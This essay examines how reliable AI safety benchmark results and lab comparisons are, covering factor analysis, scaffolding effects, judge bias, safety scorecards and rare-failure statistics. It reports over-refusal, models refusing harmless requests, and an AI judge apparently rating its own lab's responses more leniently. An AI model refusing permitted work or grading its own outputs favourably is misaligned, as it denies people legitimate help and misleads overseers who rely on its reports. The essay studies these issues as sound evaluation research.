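The three factors explain 77% of the variance in the abilities, compared with 47% for a single factor. OR-Bench-Hard measures over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, and a high score means the model answers them. The negative correlations therefore mean that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

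These correlations show how much regression to the mean to expect on another benchmark, where $r$ is now the correlation between the two benchmarks. A model that is 2 standard deviations safer than average on HarmBench should be about 1.8 standard deviations safer than average on SORRY-Bench and 1.3 to 1.5 standard deviations worse than average on OR-Bench-Hard. The correlation between the refusal strictness and truthfulness factors is only 0.01, so an average score on TruthfulQA wouldn't undermine the model's HarmBench result.

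Averaging can also hide an outlier when benchmarks reward opposite tendencies. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard have an average correlation of −0.18, so taking the mean of the three scores cancels much of what distinguishes the models. If the evaluator reverses the OR-Bench-Hard score, the average correlation rises to 0.78, and 25 well-chosen prompts can reproduce the full ranking almost perfectly. But the reversed score gives a model credit for refusing harmless requests, so the new mean consistently measures strictness, which few people would want to use as a measure of safety.

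The number of factors is less certain than the strongest correlations. Some statistical criteria favour two factors instead of three, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion. They also warn that the factor names only summarize which benchmarks group together. For example, Do-Not-Answer falls under truthfulness even though it is a set of harmful requests.

Some of the grouping could come from the scoring methods instead of the models. All four benchmarks in the refusal group use a language model as the judge, both benchmarks in the contextual-harm group search the responses for fixed phrases, and the two truthfulness benchmarks use other automatic scorers. An evaluator could test this explanation by scoring all eight sets of responses with the same judge.

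Evaluators should name the second benchmark, and the direction in which they expect the outlier to differ, before they run the repeat test. SORRY-Bench is a fair test of an outlier found on HarmBench. However, the correlations between benchmarks come from a study of very varied models, and they could be much weaker among the leading labs' latest models.

### Another test set-up

Products, unlike most safety tests, often run the model inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools, lets it check its own work or divides a task into parts. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether scaffolds change safety scores. It scored 60,112 responses from six models on four benchmarks in four set-ups. The benchmarks covered social bias (BBQ), truthfulness (TruthfulQA), refusing harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones (XSTest and part of OR-Bench), and sycophancy, the tendency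 to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses.

The set-ups were a direct question, a loop in which the model could reason and use simple tools (ReAct), a critic set-up in which a second copy of the model criticized the first one's answer, and map-reduce. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into smaller ones, answers each separately, and combines the answers. Gringras reports the share of safe responses, so here higher is better. Across all models and benchmarks, the share was 75.9% for direct questions, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce.

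These averages hide large differences between models. The table shows the five models with results on all four benchmarks.

| Model | Safe responses, direct | Safe responses, map-reduce | Sycophancy resisted, direct | Sycophancy resisted, map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 69.7% | 49.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | 66.5% | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | 66.8% | 32.2% | 33.4% |
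| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | 55.1% | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | 67.9% | 11.0% | 29.8% |

With direct questions, Claude Opus 4.6 looks like a clear outlier on the safe side, 18 points ahead of Llama 4 Maverick. With map-reduce, the gap shrinks to less than 2 points. On sycophancy alone, Opus falls from 15 points above the average of the five models to 2 points below it. Each sycophancy score comes from about 500 questions and has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so chance can't explain a change of this size.

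The change may have little to do with the models' values. BBQ, TruthfulQA and the sycophancy test are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually loses the answer options when it splits up a question. Gringras inspected the prompts in 150 map-reduce runs. Signs of answer options appeared in half of the original questions but in almost none of the smaller questions made from them. Putting the options back on 200 bias and truthfulness questions recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4. The extra text also changed the prompts in other ways, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how much of the loss came from the missing options.

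Question format can change how models rank, even without a scaffold. Gringras gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. On 70 sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 scored highest in multiple-choice form, with 57.1% against 42.1% for Opus. In open-ended form, Opus scored highest, with 75.0% against 60.0% for GPT-5.2. On 60 bias questions, GPT-5.2 had the lowest multiple-choice score, 90.0%, but it scored 99.2% in open-ended form, where all five models were within 2.5 points of each other. An AI judge scored the open-ended answers and a program scored the multiple-choice ones, so some of the difference could come from the scoring method.

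Small technical choices can have similar effects. An earlier post by Gringras, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, recounts how official testers from the US, the UK and Singapore gave the same model the same maths test and got different results, which they traced to how their programs read the answers and how long the answers could be. Gringras made a similar mistake in a side experiment, where a program looking for a capital letter as the answer mistook the word "I" at the start of a sentence for a choice. Fixing this cut the gap between two scaffolds from 48 points to 15. If an outlier appears or disappears when the set-up changes, the evaluator should read some of the raw responses before drawing any conclusion.

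The rule for this repeat should depend on how people will use the model. If a company plans to use it only as a chatbot, a result under map-reduce doesn't matter much. If the company plans to build an agent, it should test the model in that agent and require the outlier to stay on the same side of the average there.

### Outliers in overall safety

Gringras also asked whether a model's average over all the benchmarks and set-ups would hold up if someone chose different ones. The answer is a generalizability coefficient, this time with changes of benchmark and set-up, instead of judge, as sources of error. With $n_b$ benchmarks and $n_s$ set-ups it is

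$$G=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}\times\text{benchmark}}}{n_b}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}\times\text{set-up}}}{n_s}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{n_b n_s}}$$

The top line is the variance of the models' general safety. The interaction between model and benchmark is the variance left in benchmark scores after removing each model's general level and each benchmark's difficulty. It is large when different models do well on different benchmarks. The interaction between model and set-up works the same way.

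The coefficient for the five models in the table was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The estimate is low mainly because of the interaction between model and benchmark, which accounts for 58.8% of the random variance. The variance of general safety is only about 7 squared points, a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The interaction variance, calculated from the published figures, is roughly 70 squared points, so a model's score on any one benchmark is typically about 8 points away from what its general safety would predict. Averaging over four benchmarks reduces the interaction variance to about 17 squared points, which is still more than twice the variance in general safety that the average is supposed to detect.

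With direct questions, for example, GPT-5.2 had the second-best result on sycophancy but refused 57% of the harmless requests, compared with 31% for the average model. Whether it looks safer or less safe than average depends on how much weight each benchmark gets. More prompts or set-ups wouldn't solve this problem, since with four benchmarks the coefficient would stay below 0.3 for any number of set-ups. More benchmarks would help, but slowly. Gringras estimates that 12 benchmarks and eight set-ups would give a coefficient of 0.51.

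The interval is so wide because there are only five models. The estimate also changes under other reasonable choices, to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and 0.37 with a method that can include the sixth model, Gemini 3 Pro. The earlier post reported a coefficient of 0.000, with an interval up to 0.752, and concluded that no overall score from these data had any reliability. Gringras later revised the estimate after removing faulty records, including 2,000 sycophancy responses that had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. The new interval is so wide that the overall score could be useless or very good. The study therefore doesn't support calling any model an outlier in overall safety, but it doesn't rule out such outliers.

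The coefficient is also likely to be low however many models are tested. If strict models do well on harmful requests and badly on harmless ones, a collection with both kinds of test will always have a large interaction between model and benchmark, which lowers the coefficient. The factor analysis found this trade-off across 134 models, which is much stronger evidence than a coefficient calculated from five.

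### Which property the model is an outlier in

A model can be a persistent outlier in a particular property measured under stated conditions. Refusal strictness is the best candidate for such a property, because HarmBench and SORRY-Bench rank models in nearly the same order and because clear outliers on HarmBench can remain outliers under a dozen different judge instructions. A low unsafe rate is still ambiguous without the over-refusal rate, because most models with few unsafe responses are simply strict. Being better than average at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones is more impressive than a record score on either, because it goes against the usual trade-off.

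A claim about truthfulness needs its own evidence. The two truthfulness benchmarks correlate at 0.52, so about half of a model's lead on one should disappear on the other. Contextual harm is more doubtful because it may partly reflect a shared scoring method. For sycophancy, the evaluator should name the set-up and the question format, because changing either one can remove a 15-point lead.

If the model at 15% in the example passed the repeats, the report could say that it complies with harmful requests more often than the average of these 20 models, on two benchmarks and under three judges, when users question it directly. If it passed only the repeat with new prompts, the claim would cover only its unsafe rate on one benchmark with one judge.

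## Comparing labs instead of models

People often judge a lab by the results of a few of its models. If four of them have high unsafe rates, people may expect the lab's next model to be unsafe too. That expectation assumes that the lab's models are similarly safe, perhaps because they share data, training methods or policies. To check this assumption, an evaluator needs to know how much models from the same lab differ, as well as how noisy each score is.

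### Labs, models and noise

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter describe a statistical model for pupils nested within schools, which extends easily to a third level. For AI models nested within labs, the score of model $k$ from lab $j$ is

$$x_{jk}=\mu+L_j+M_{jk}+e_{jk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $L_j$ is the distance of the lab's general level from that average, $M_{jk}$ is the distance of the model's true rate from its lab's level, and $e_{jk}$ is noise. If these have variances $\sigma^2_L$, $\sigma^2_M$ and $\sigma^2_e$, the average score of $m$ models from one lab has a reliability of

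$$R_{\text{lab}}=\frac{\sigma^2_L}{\sigma^2_L+\dfrac{\sigma^2_M+\sigma^2_e}{m}}$$

Suppose the 20 models in the example come from five labs with four models each, and the between-model variance of 4.0 consists of 1.0 between labs and 3.0 within labs. The noise variance is still 2.25. Averaging four models divides the within-lab and noise variances by four, so a lab's average has a reliability of $1.0/(1.0+0.75+0.56)=0.43$. Unlimited prompts would remove only the 0.56, which would raise the reliability to 0.57. The remaining uncertainty comes from having only four models per lab.

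| Models per lab | Reliability with 400 prompts per model | Reliability with unlimited prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Spreading the same number of prompts over more models makes lab comparisons much more reliable. With 1,600 prompts per lab, testing 16 models on 100 prompts each gives a reliability of 0.57, the same as testing four models on unlimited prompts. However, few labs have 16 comparable models. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the estimated cost of getting past a model's safeguards varied more than a hundredfold across four models from four labs, but with only one model per lab, it's impossible to tell how much of that difference is due to the labs.

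The standard error of a lab's average should include the differences between the lab's own models. It is then 1.15 points, and two labs' averages must be 3.2 points apart to differ significantly. Pooling a lab's 1,600 responses and treating them as independent ignores those differences, which lowers the standard error to 0.75 points and the required gap to 2.1. With the 2.1-point threshold, about one pair of labs in five would seem to differ even if all labs had the same general level.

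An evaluator who only wants to compare the labs' current models doesn't face this problem. If the four models are a lab's whole product range, the evaluator is estimating their average true rate, and differences between them are not a source of error. The reliability is then $1.75/2.31=0.76$. The lower figure of 0.43 applies to claims about how the lab builds models in general, and predictions about its next model depend on such claims.

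That prediction is weak in the example. If a lab's four models average 12%, the best estimate for its next model is 10.9%, with a 95% interval from 7.2% to 14.6%. The interval for a model from an unknown lab is barely wider, from 6.1% to 13.9%. Sibling scores also add little information about a model that already has its own score. If a model scores 10% and its three siblings average 12%, the hierarchical shrinkage estimate for that model is about 10.3%.

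### Five labs are very few

The between-lab variance of 1.0 was given in the example, but a real evaluator would have to estimate it. The evaluator can subtract noise as before, except that differences between a lab's own models now count as noise too. In the example, the scores within each lab should have an average variance of about 5.25, which adds $5.25/4=1.31$ to the variance of the lab averages. The lab averages should have a variance of about 2.31, and subtracting 1.31 leaves the between-lab variance of 1.0.

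Even if the data gave exactly these figures, they would be weak evidence that labs differ. The ratio of 2.31 to 1.31 is 1.76, and a ratio at least this large would occur 19% of the time if all five labs had the same general level. If lab levels, models and errors all follow bell curves, the 95% interval for the reliability of a lab's average runs from 0 to 0.93. A four-model average could therefore be anywhere from useless to highly reliable as a measure of a lab's general level.

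Estimates from real data would also vary around these figures. With a true between-lab variance of 1.0, the estimated variance would be zero or negative 31% of the time, and a test at the 5% level would detect a difference between labs only 19% of the time. Adding models from the same five labs makes each lab's average more reliable, but the evaluator still has only five labs from which to estimate the variance. With 20 labs of four models each, the test would detect a difference about half the time.

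### How much of the variance belongs to the lab

The example assumes that labs account for a quarter of the variance in true rates, but the real share should be treated as unknown. *Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) provides relevant evidence but no sound estimate of that share. Li and colleagues tested 26 models from 14 organisations on a large collection of safety tasks, then correlated the models' results across the tasks. Models from the same organisation had more similar results than models from different ones. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because related models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, share training data, which may matter more for safety than size does.

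A correlation across tasks shows that siblings tend to have the same strengths and weaknesses, but not that they are equally safe. If one model has unsafe rates of 5%, 10% and 20% on three tasks and its sibling has 10%, 15% and 25%, their results are perfectly correlated, although the sibling is 5 percentage points worse on every task. The study also has fewer than two models per organisation on average, which is too few to measure the variation within organisations well. Models from different organisations that were trained for the same two languages also tended to have similar results, so a shared organisation isn't the only source of similarity.

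Shared weaknesses can make labs look more different than they are. When all models answer the same prompts, models from the same lab may fail on the same ones, which pushes their scores up or down together. Suppose errors correlate at 0.4 between models from different labs and 0.7 between models from the same lab. With an error variance of 2.25, the extra correlation adds $0.3\times2.25=0.68$ to the estimated between-lab variance, so a true variance of 1.0 would appear as about 1.7. An evaluator can avoid this by randomly splitting the prompts in half and measuring the covariance between one model's score on one half and a same-lab model's score on the other, since the two scores then have no prompts in common.

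### Other differences between labs

Even a well-measured gap between two labs may have little to do with how carefully they work on safety. If unsafe rates across the industry fell by 2 points a year, and one lab's tested models were nine months newer than another's, the newer models would lead by 1.5 points. That is larger than the 1-point standard deviation between labs in the example.

The usual remedy is to adjust for release date and model size, as education researchers adjust exam results for pupils' earlier attainment. The comparison is imperfect because a school has limited control over which pupils it admits, while a lab decides how large its models are and when to release them. A customer who wants the safest model available today shouldn't adjust for either, but someone who wants to know whose training methods work better should, provided that the labs' models overlap in size and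 date. If one lab makes only large models and another only small ones, no adjustment can separate the effect of the lab from the effect of size.

A lab may not have a single level of safety. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter describe two institutions, one of which gets better results with people who start from a low baseline and the other with people who start from a high one. Similarly, one lab's small models could be safer than another's while its large models are less safe, so the labs' ranking would depend on which sizes the evaluator tested.

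Some models also belong to more than one lab, because companies often take another developer's open model and train it further. The resulting model's safety depends on both companies. Education researchers have the same problem when they compare secondary schools, because exam results partly reflect the primary school a pupil attended. They classify each pupil by both schools, and an evaluator can likewise classify each model by both the original developer and the company that adapted it.

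The choice of models can unintentionally bias a comparison between labs. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) planned to test Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro alongside flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The free access allowed only 250 requests a day and ran out after 13 of the first 100 calls, so the study used the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash instead. That model had the highest unsafe rate, which Afrasyab attributes partly to its size. A chart labeled with company names would not have shown the substitution. Labs can also influence the selection by testing many variants and publishing the best.

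### When a lab's own model is the judge

Afrasyab mainly studied a different bias. A judge model from one of the labs being compared may be lenient toward its own lab's responses. Testing more prompts or more models from that lab won't reveal this bias, because it can lower the unsafe rates of all the lab's models together and look just like a real difference between labs.

The study took 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical chats, and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A response counted as safe if the model acknowledged the missing information, expressed uncertainty or asked a question, and as unsafe if it gave a confident answer. GPT-5.5 first judged all the responses. Afrasyab then had all four models judge the same 200 responses, including their own.

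| Model | Unsafe rate, GPT-5.5 as only judge | Unsafe rate, three judges from other labs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 ranked second when it judged itself and third when the other judges rated it. Part of this difference arises because GPT-5.5 was more lenient overall, passing 84% of all responses while the other judges passed between 72% and 81%. Adjusting for this reduces its apparent self-preference from 16 points to 11. In a regression that adjusts for each judge's leniency, GPT-5.5's estimated self-preference was 0.52 in log odds, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 1.35, so it could be zero.

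The evidence is stronger for the four labs together. The shared effect was 0.35 in log odds (interval 0.16 to 0.56), which would raise a 70% pass rate to about 77%. To get a p-value, Afrasyab compared the true pairing of judges and models with all 24 ways of assigning each model its "own" judge, with no judge used twice. The true pairing gave the largest effect, so $p=1/24=0.04$, the lowest value possible with four labs. The interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of prompts but not from the choice of labs. Afrasyab added this whole analysis after the original plan.

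Afrasyab also cautions that the study can't attribute the effect to the provider. Each lab supplied one model, which served as both test subject and judge, so a judge may prefer responses written in its own style. An experiment with several models per lab could test whether a judge also favours other models from its lab. If style is the cause, a judge from an outside lab could still be biased, because it may prefer the style of one of the labs it is judging.

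A comparison of labs should use the same outside judges to label every model's responses. The last column of the table leaves out only each model's own judge, so each model gets a different set of three judges, some stricter than others. A mixed panel is less risky than a single judge from a competing lab. Afrasyab found that removing any one judge from the full panel of four did not change the order of the models.

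Outside AI judges can still misjudge every lab's models. Two independent clinicians labeled 50 of the responses and rated 52% and 70% of them safe, while the AI judges rated between 66% and 84% of the same responses safe. Evaluators who compare labs should therefore have people check a sample of each lab's responses to see whether the judge's errors differ between labs.

### Scorecards that grade the company

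Another approach is to assess labs' practices directly. The best-known example is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Most indicators concern policies and practices, including whistleblower protection and outside testing. The institute collected public evidence and sent the companies a survey, which five answered.

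Seven experts in AI research and governance gave the grades. Each reviewer graded only some of the domains and decided how much weight each indicator deserved. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers (from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F), averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain averages.

The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much the reviewers differed or put a standard error on any score. The published comments show that the reviewers disagreed. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. Publishing anonymous grades, or just the standard deviation for each company and domain, would solve most of this problem.

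Small gaps between companies' overall scores mean little. If all seven reviewers had graded every domain, one reviewer raising one grade by one step, for example from D to D+, would add about 0.01 to a company's overall score. The effect is larger with fewer reviewers per domain. Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by 0.01. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 from the previous edition, which lowered its grade from C+ to C in the scorecard, although the report's text still gives it a C+.

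The next table compares three editions, using scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
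| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | 0.33 |

The top three companies kept the same order and stayed at least half a grade point ahead of the rest. They also led the first edition in December 2024, when Anthropic received a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, xAI a D− and Meta an F, according to UNU's *AI Safety Alert*. The order of the other companies is much less stable. Scores in the last two editions have a correlation of 0.96 across the eight companies graded in both, but only 0.14 across the five outside the top three. Those five were within 0.2 points of each other in Winter 2025, so even small changes could reorder them.

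A change in rank between editions may reflect a real change in a company's practices rather than noise. xAI fell from fourth to seventh after reports that its chatbot had produced sexual images of minors. But it also left the survey unanswered for the first time since the first edition, and answering the survey is one of the indicators. The Future of Life Institute also added two indicators in 2026, on safety incidents and military use, and its review panel grew from six members in Summer 2025 to seven in 2026, one of them new. To separate these causes, the institute could ask some reviewers to regrade the previous edition's evidence under the new criteria.

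Changed criteria are an even bigger problem for an index of how openly AI developers share information. Stanford (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, the first year with updated indicators. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 and now rank last and second-to-last. Stanford concludes that some companies have become much less open, but readers can't tell from the totals alone how much of the drop comes from the new indicators.

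This kind of scorecard avoids the problem of too few models because it can assess a company's policies, such as its whistleblower policy, without sampling its models. But it depends on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify their claims and that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. The grades are also a weak measure of how often a lab's models give harmful responses. Safety benchmarks are four of the nine indicators in one domain, Current Harms, so with equal weights they would determine about 7% of the overall score. Meta ranks above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall, but it has a D− in Current Harms, while they each have a C−.

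## Why rare failures break these methods

Each model in the example gave about 40 unsafe responses, which is enough to compare them. The failures that worry people most, such as real help with building a weapon, are much rarer. But a model that fails on one request in 1,000 will still fail about 1,000 times in a million requests.

### The same test at an average rate of 0.1%

Suppose the 20 models have an average unsafe rate of 0.1% instead of 10%, with the same relative spread. Their true rates had a standard deviation of 2 points around 10%, or 20% of the average, so the standard deviation is now 0.02 points. Each model still answers its own 400 prompts. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.001\times0.999/400}$, or 0.158 points, which is eight times the true spread. Reliability falls from 0.64 to

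$$R=\frac{0.02^2}{0.02^2+0.158^2}=0.016$$

For rare failures, reliability depends almost entirely on how many failures the test should find. Let $\lambda$ be the expected number of failures for an average model, and $c$ the relative spread. The expected counts have a variance of $(\lambda c)^2$ across models, and chance adds a variance of about $\lambda$, so

$$R\approx\frac{\lambda c^2}{1+\lambda c^2}$$

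With a relative spread of 20%, a reliability of 0.64 takes about 40 to 44 failures per model, however rare they are:

| Average unsafe rate | Reliability with 400 prompts | Prompts per model for a reliability of 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 400 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 4,400 |
| 0.1% | 0.016 | 44,400 |
| 0.01% | 0.0016 | 444,400 |

If the average failure rate is 0.1%, an average model has a 67% chance of passing all 400 prompts, and a model that fails three times as often has a 30% chance. About 13 of the 20 models would tie with a perfect score, and a much less safe model could easily be among them.

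Comparing hospitals by deaths after surgery presents the same difficulty. In *Surgical Mortality as an Indicator of Hospital Quality*, Dimick, Welch and Birkmeyer (2004) calculated how many operations a hospital must perform before anyone could reliably detect that its death rate is double the national average. A hospital would need to perform 64 craniotomies (operations that open the skull), which have an average death rate of 10.7%, or 2,668 hip replacements, which have a rate of 0.3%. Over three years, a third of hospitals performed enough craniotomies, but fewer than 1% performed enough hip replacements. Of the seven operations studied, heart bypass surgery was the only one that most hospitals performed often enough. The minimums for craniotomy and hip replacement both correspond to about seven or eight expected deaths at the average rate, so if models fail on 0.1% of prompts on average,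 detecting one that fails twice as often would take about 8,000 prompts.

Even a large excess is hard to detect in a small sample. According to *Individual surgeon mortality rates* (2016), British bowel-cancer surgeons reported a median of 55 operations over three years, with a median 90-day death rate of 3%. A surgeon with triple that death rate would have only about a 20% chance of being identified as an outlier. Raising the chance to 90% would take more than 200 operations. *Assessing quality of hepato-pancreato-biliary surgery* (2024) reports a similar problem for hospitals that perform liver and pancreas operations. The benchmark death rate for minor liver surgery was 0.6%, and a hospital with 200 operations would count as an outlier only if its rate was at least 2.5 percentage points higher, or about five times the benchmark.

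### What zero failures can show

When a model has no failures, its measured rate is 0% and the usual standard error is also zero. The evaluator can still calculate an upper bound on the true rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$$

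For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the bound is about $3/n$, which is called the rule of three. For 400 prompts, it gives 0.75%.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained the rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not seen a particular complication in more than 30 cases. Drug companies also use it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, describes it as a regulatory requirement for side effects that never appeared in a trial and notes that medical articles discussed it as early as 1975.

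A perfect score on 400 prompts is therefore compatible with a true failure rate more than seven times the average of 0.1%. To show that a model's rate is below 0.1%, an evaluator would need about 3,000 prompts without a failure. Even a model with a true rate of 0.05% would pass that test only 22% of the time.

A hospital that has reported no deaths from an operation may be no safer than others. *The Zero Mortality Paradox in Surgery* (Dimick and Welch, 2007) compared such hospitals with others in a later period, for five operations. According to the medical news site MDedge, the later death rates were similar for most of the operations, such as 6.0% and 6.6% for colon cancer surgery. For pancreatic cancer surgery, the hospitals with no earlier deaths had a significantly higher death rate, 11.2% compared with 8.7%. For all five operations, the hospitals with no earlier deaths also had fewer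 patients, which made a run without deaths more likely. Similarly, when a safety table compares models tested on different numbers of prompts, perfect scores will tend to go to the models tested on the fewest.

The upper bound can also mislead if an evaluator uses it as an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that people may apply the rule of three to one option and a different method to another. Suppose model A has no failures in 400 prompts and model B has one. If an evaluator reports A's upper bound (0.75%) and B's measured rate (0.25%), A appears to fail three times as often as B, even though it had no failures. The paper also warns that combining upper bounds overstates the risk even more. If A's 400 prompts fall into ten hazard categories of 40, each category has an upper bound of 7.2%. Averaging the ten bounds gives 7.2% for the whole test, almost ten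 times the bound calculated from all 400 prompts.

A cautious estimate can also favor the model that is probably less safe. Suppose a developer is choosing between an old model with a known unsafe rate of 0.5% and a new one with no failures in 400 prompts. If the developer uses a cautious estimate of 0.75% for the new model, the old one looks safer. But if all rates were equally plausible before the test, there is an 86% chance that the new model is safer.

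Assuming that all rates are equally plausible is a choice of prior, the distribution of true rates that the evaluator assumes before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that different priors meant to assume as little as possible can give conflicting estimates. For zero failures in 400 prompts, a flat prior gives an average estimate of 0.25%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.12%. The article recommends basing the prior on whatever real information is available and using the full range of plausible rates it produces. For AI models, results from other models are an obvious source, but relying on them can hide a dangerous model.

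### How shrinkage hides a bad model

For rare failures, the convenient form of shrinkage is the gamma-Poisson model. It assumes that the number of failures in $n$ prompts follows a Poisson distribution, in which a model with true rate $p$ has $k$ failures with probability

$$\frac{e^{-np}(np)^k}{k!}$$

It also assumes that the models' true rates follow a gamma distribution, which plays the same role as the beta distribution used earlier. A gamma distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ has a mean of $a/b$ and a relative spread of $1/\sqrt{a}$. A relative spread of 20% requires $a=25$, and a mean of 0.1% then requires $b=25{,}000$. The corrected score for a model with $x$ failures is

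$$\frac{a+x}{b+n}=\frac{25+x}{25{,}400}$$

Suppose a model fails 3 of 400 prompts, a raw rate of 0.75%. Its corrected score is $28/25{,}400=0.11\%$, almost the same as the average, with a 95% interval from 0.07% to 0.15%. The correction treats the model as if it had already answered 25,000 other prompts with 25 failures, so 400 new prompts make little difference. Even if the model failed 26 of the 400 prompts, a raw rate of 6.5%, its corrected score would be only 0.2%.

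The arithmetic is right if the prior is right. But this gamma distribution practically rules out a model with a true rate of 1%, which would be 45 standard deviations above the average. Now suppose that 95% of models have a rate of 0.1% and the other 5% have a rate of 1%, perhaps because their developers skipped a stage of safety training. Call these the bad models. In 400 prompts, an average model should have 0.4 failures and a bad one should have 4. The chance of exactly 3 failures is 0.7% for an average model and 19.5% for a bad one, so by Bayes's rule the probability that a model with 3 failures is bad is

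$$\frac{0.05\times0.195}{0.05\times0.195+0.95\times0.00715}=0.59$$

The table compares the two priors for other counts. The last column gives the model's expected rate if 5% of models are bad.

| Failures in 400 prompts | Corrected score, gamma prior | Probability that the model is bad, mixture prior | Corrected score, mixture prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.1% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.10% | 1% | 0.11% |
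| 2 | 0.11% | 13% | 0.21% |
| 3 | 0.11% | 59% | 0.63% |
| 4 | 0.11% | 93% | 0.94% |

Under the mixture prior, the corrected score of 0.63% for 3 failures also describes the model poorly, because no model has a true rate near 0.63%. The model is either average or ten times worse, so the evaluator should report the probability of each.

Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, has had to defend a similar correction in its public comparison of hospitals. DOTmed's *New analysis finds Medicare program underestimates heart attack mortality rates* (2017) describes a study of the comparison in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. The statistical model moved small hospitals' heart-attack death rates toward the national average, and the study found that the resulting figures were too low.

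### Why the data seldom settle the choice of prior

The 20 scores contain too little information to choose between the two priors. If all 20 models are average, at least one of them will have 3 or more failures in about 15% of tables. If each model has a 5% chance of being bad, this will happen in about 61% of tables. Seeing a model with 3 or more failures therefore favours the mixture by a factor of about four, which isn't enough to persuade someone who started out confident that there were no bad models. Seeing no such model is also only weak evidence against the mixture, because none of the 20 models is bad in 36% of tables drawn from it, and a bad model has 2 or fewer failures 24% of the time.

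The evaluator then has to choose a prior using information from outside the table, such as evidence that a developer skipped safety training or that a similar model failed in use. Without such information, the evaluator can reasonably calculate the result under both priors and see whether it changes. Here it changes from "almost average" to "probably bad", so the evaluator should test the model again before publishing either answer. With 1,000 new prompts, an average model should have about one failure and a bad one about ten.

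### Bell curves and estimated variances

Earlier calculations assumed that errors follow a bell curve, but the distribution is extremely lopsided when the expected number of failures is 0.4. An average model has no failures 67% of the time, one 27% of the time, and two or more 6% of the time.

The raw-score test, which flags scores more than 1.96 standard errors from the average, now flags any model with two or more failures. It wrongly flags 6% of average models as less safe than average and none as safer, when it should wrongly flag 2.5% each way. A table of 20 average models has a 72% chance of containing at least one false flag. A model that never fails can't be flagged as safer than average, because zero failures is the most common result for an average model.

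Exact calculations with the binomial or Poisson distribution correct the false-alarm rate, but they can't make up for having so few failures. A one-sided exact test at the 5% level needs 3 failures to flag a model as worse than average, and a model three times worse than average will reach 3 only about 12% of the time.

Shrinkage also requires a good estimate of the between-model variance. In this example, true differences between models add only 1.6% to the variance from chance. With 20 models, the estimate of the between-model variance has a standard error of about 32% of the chance variance, which is 20 times the between-model variance itself. Detecting the between-model variance reliably would take tens of thousands of models.

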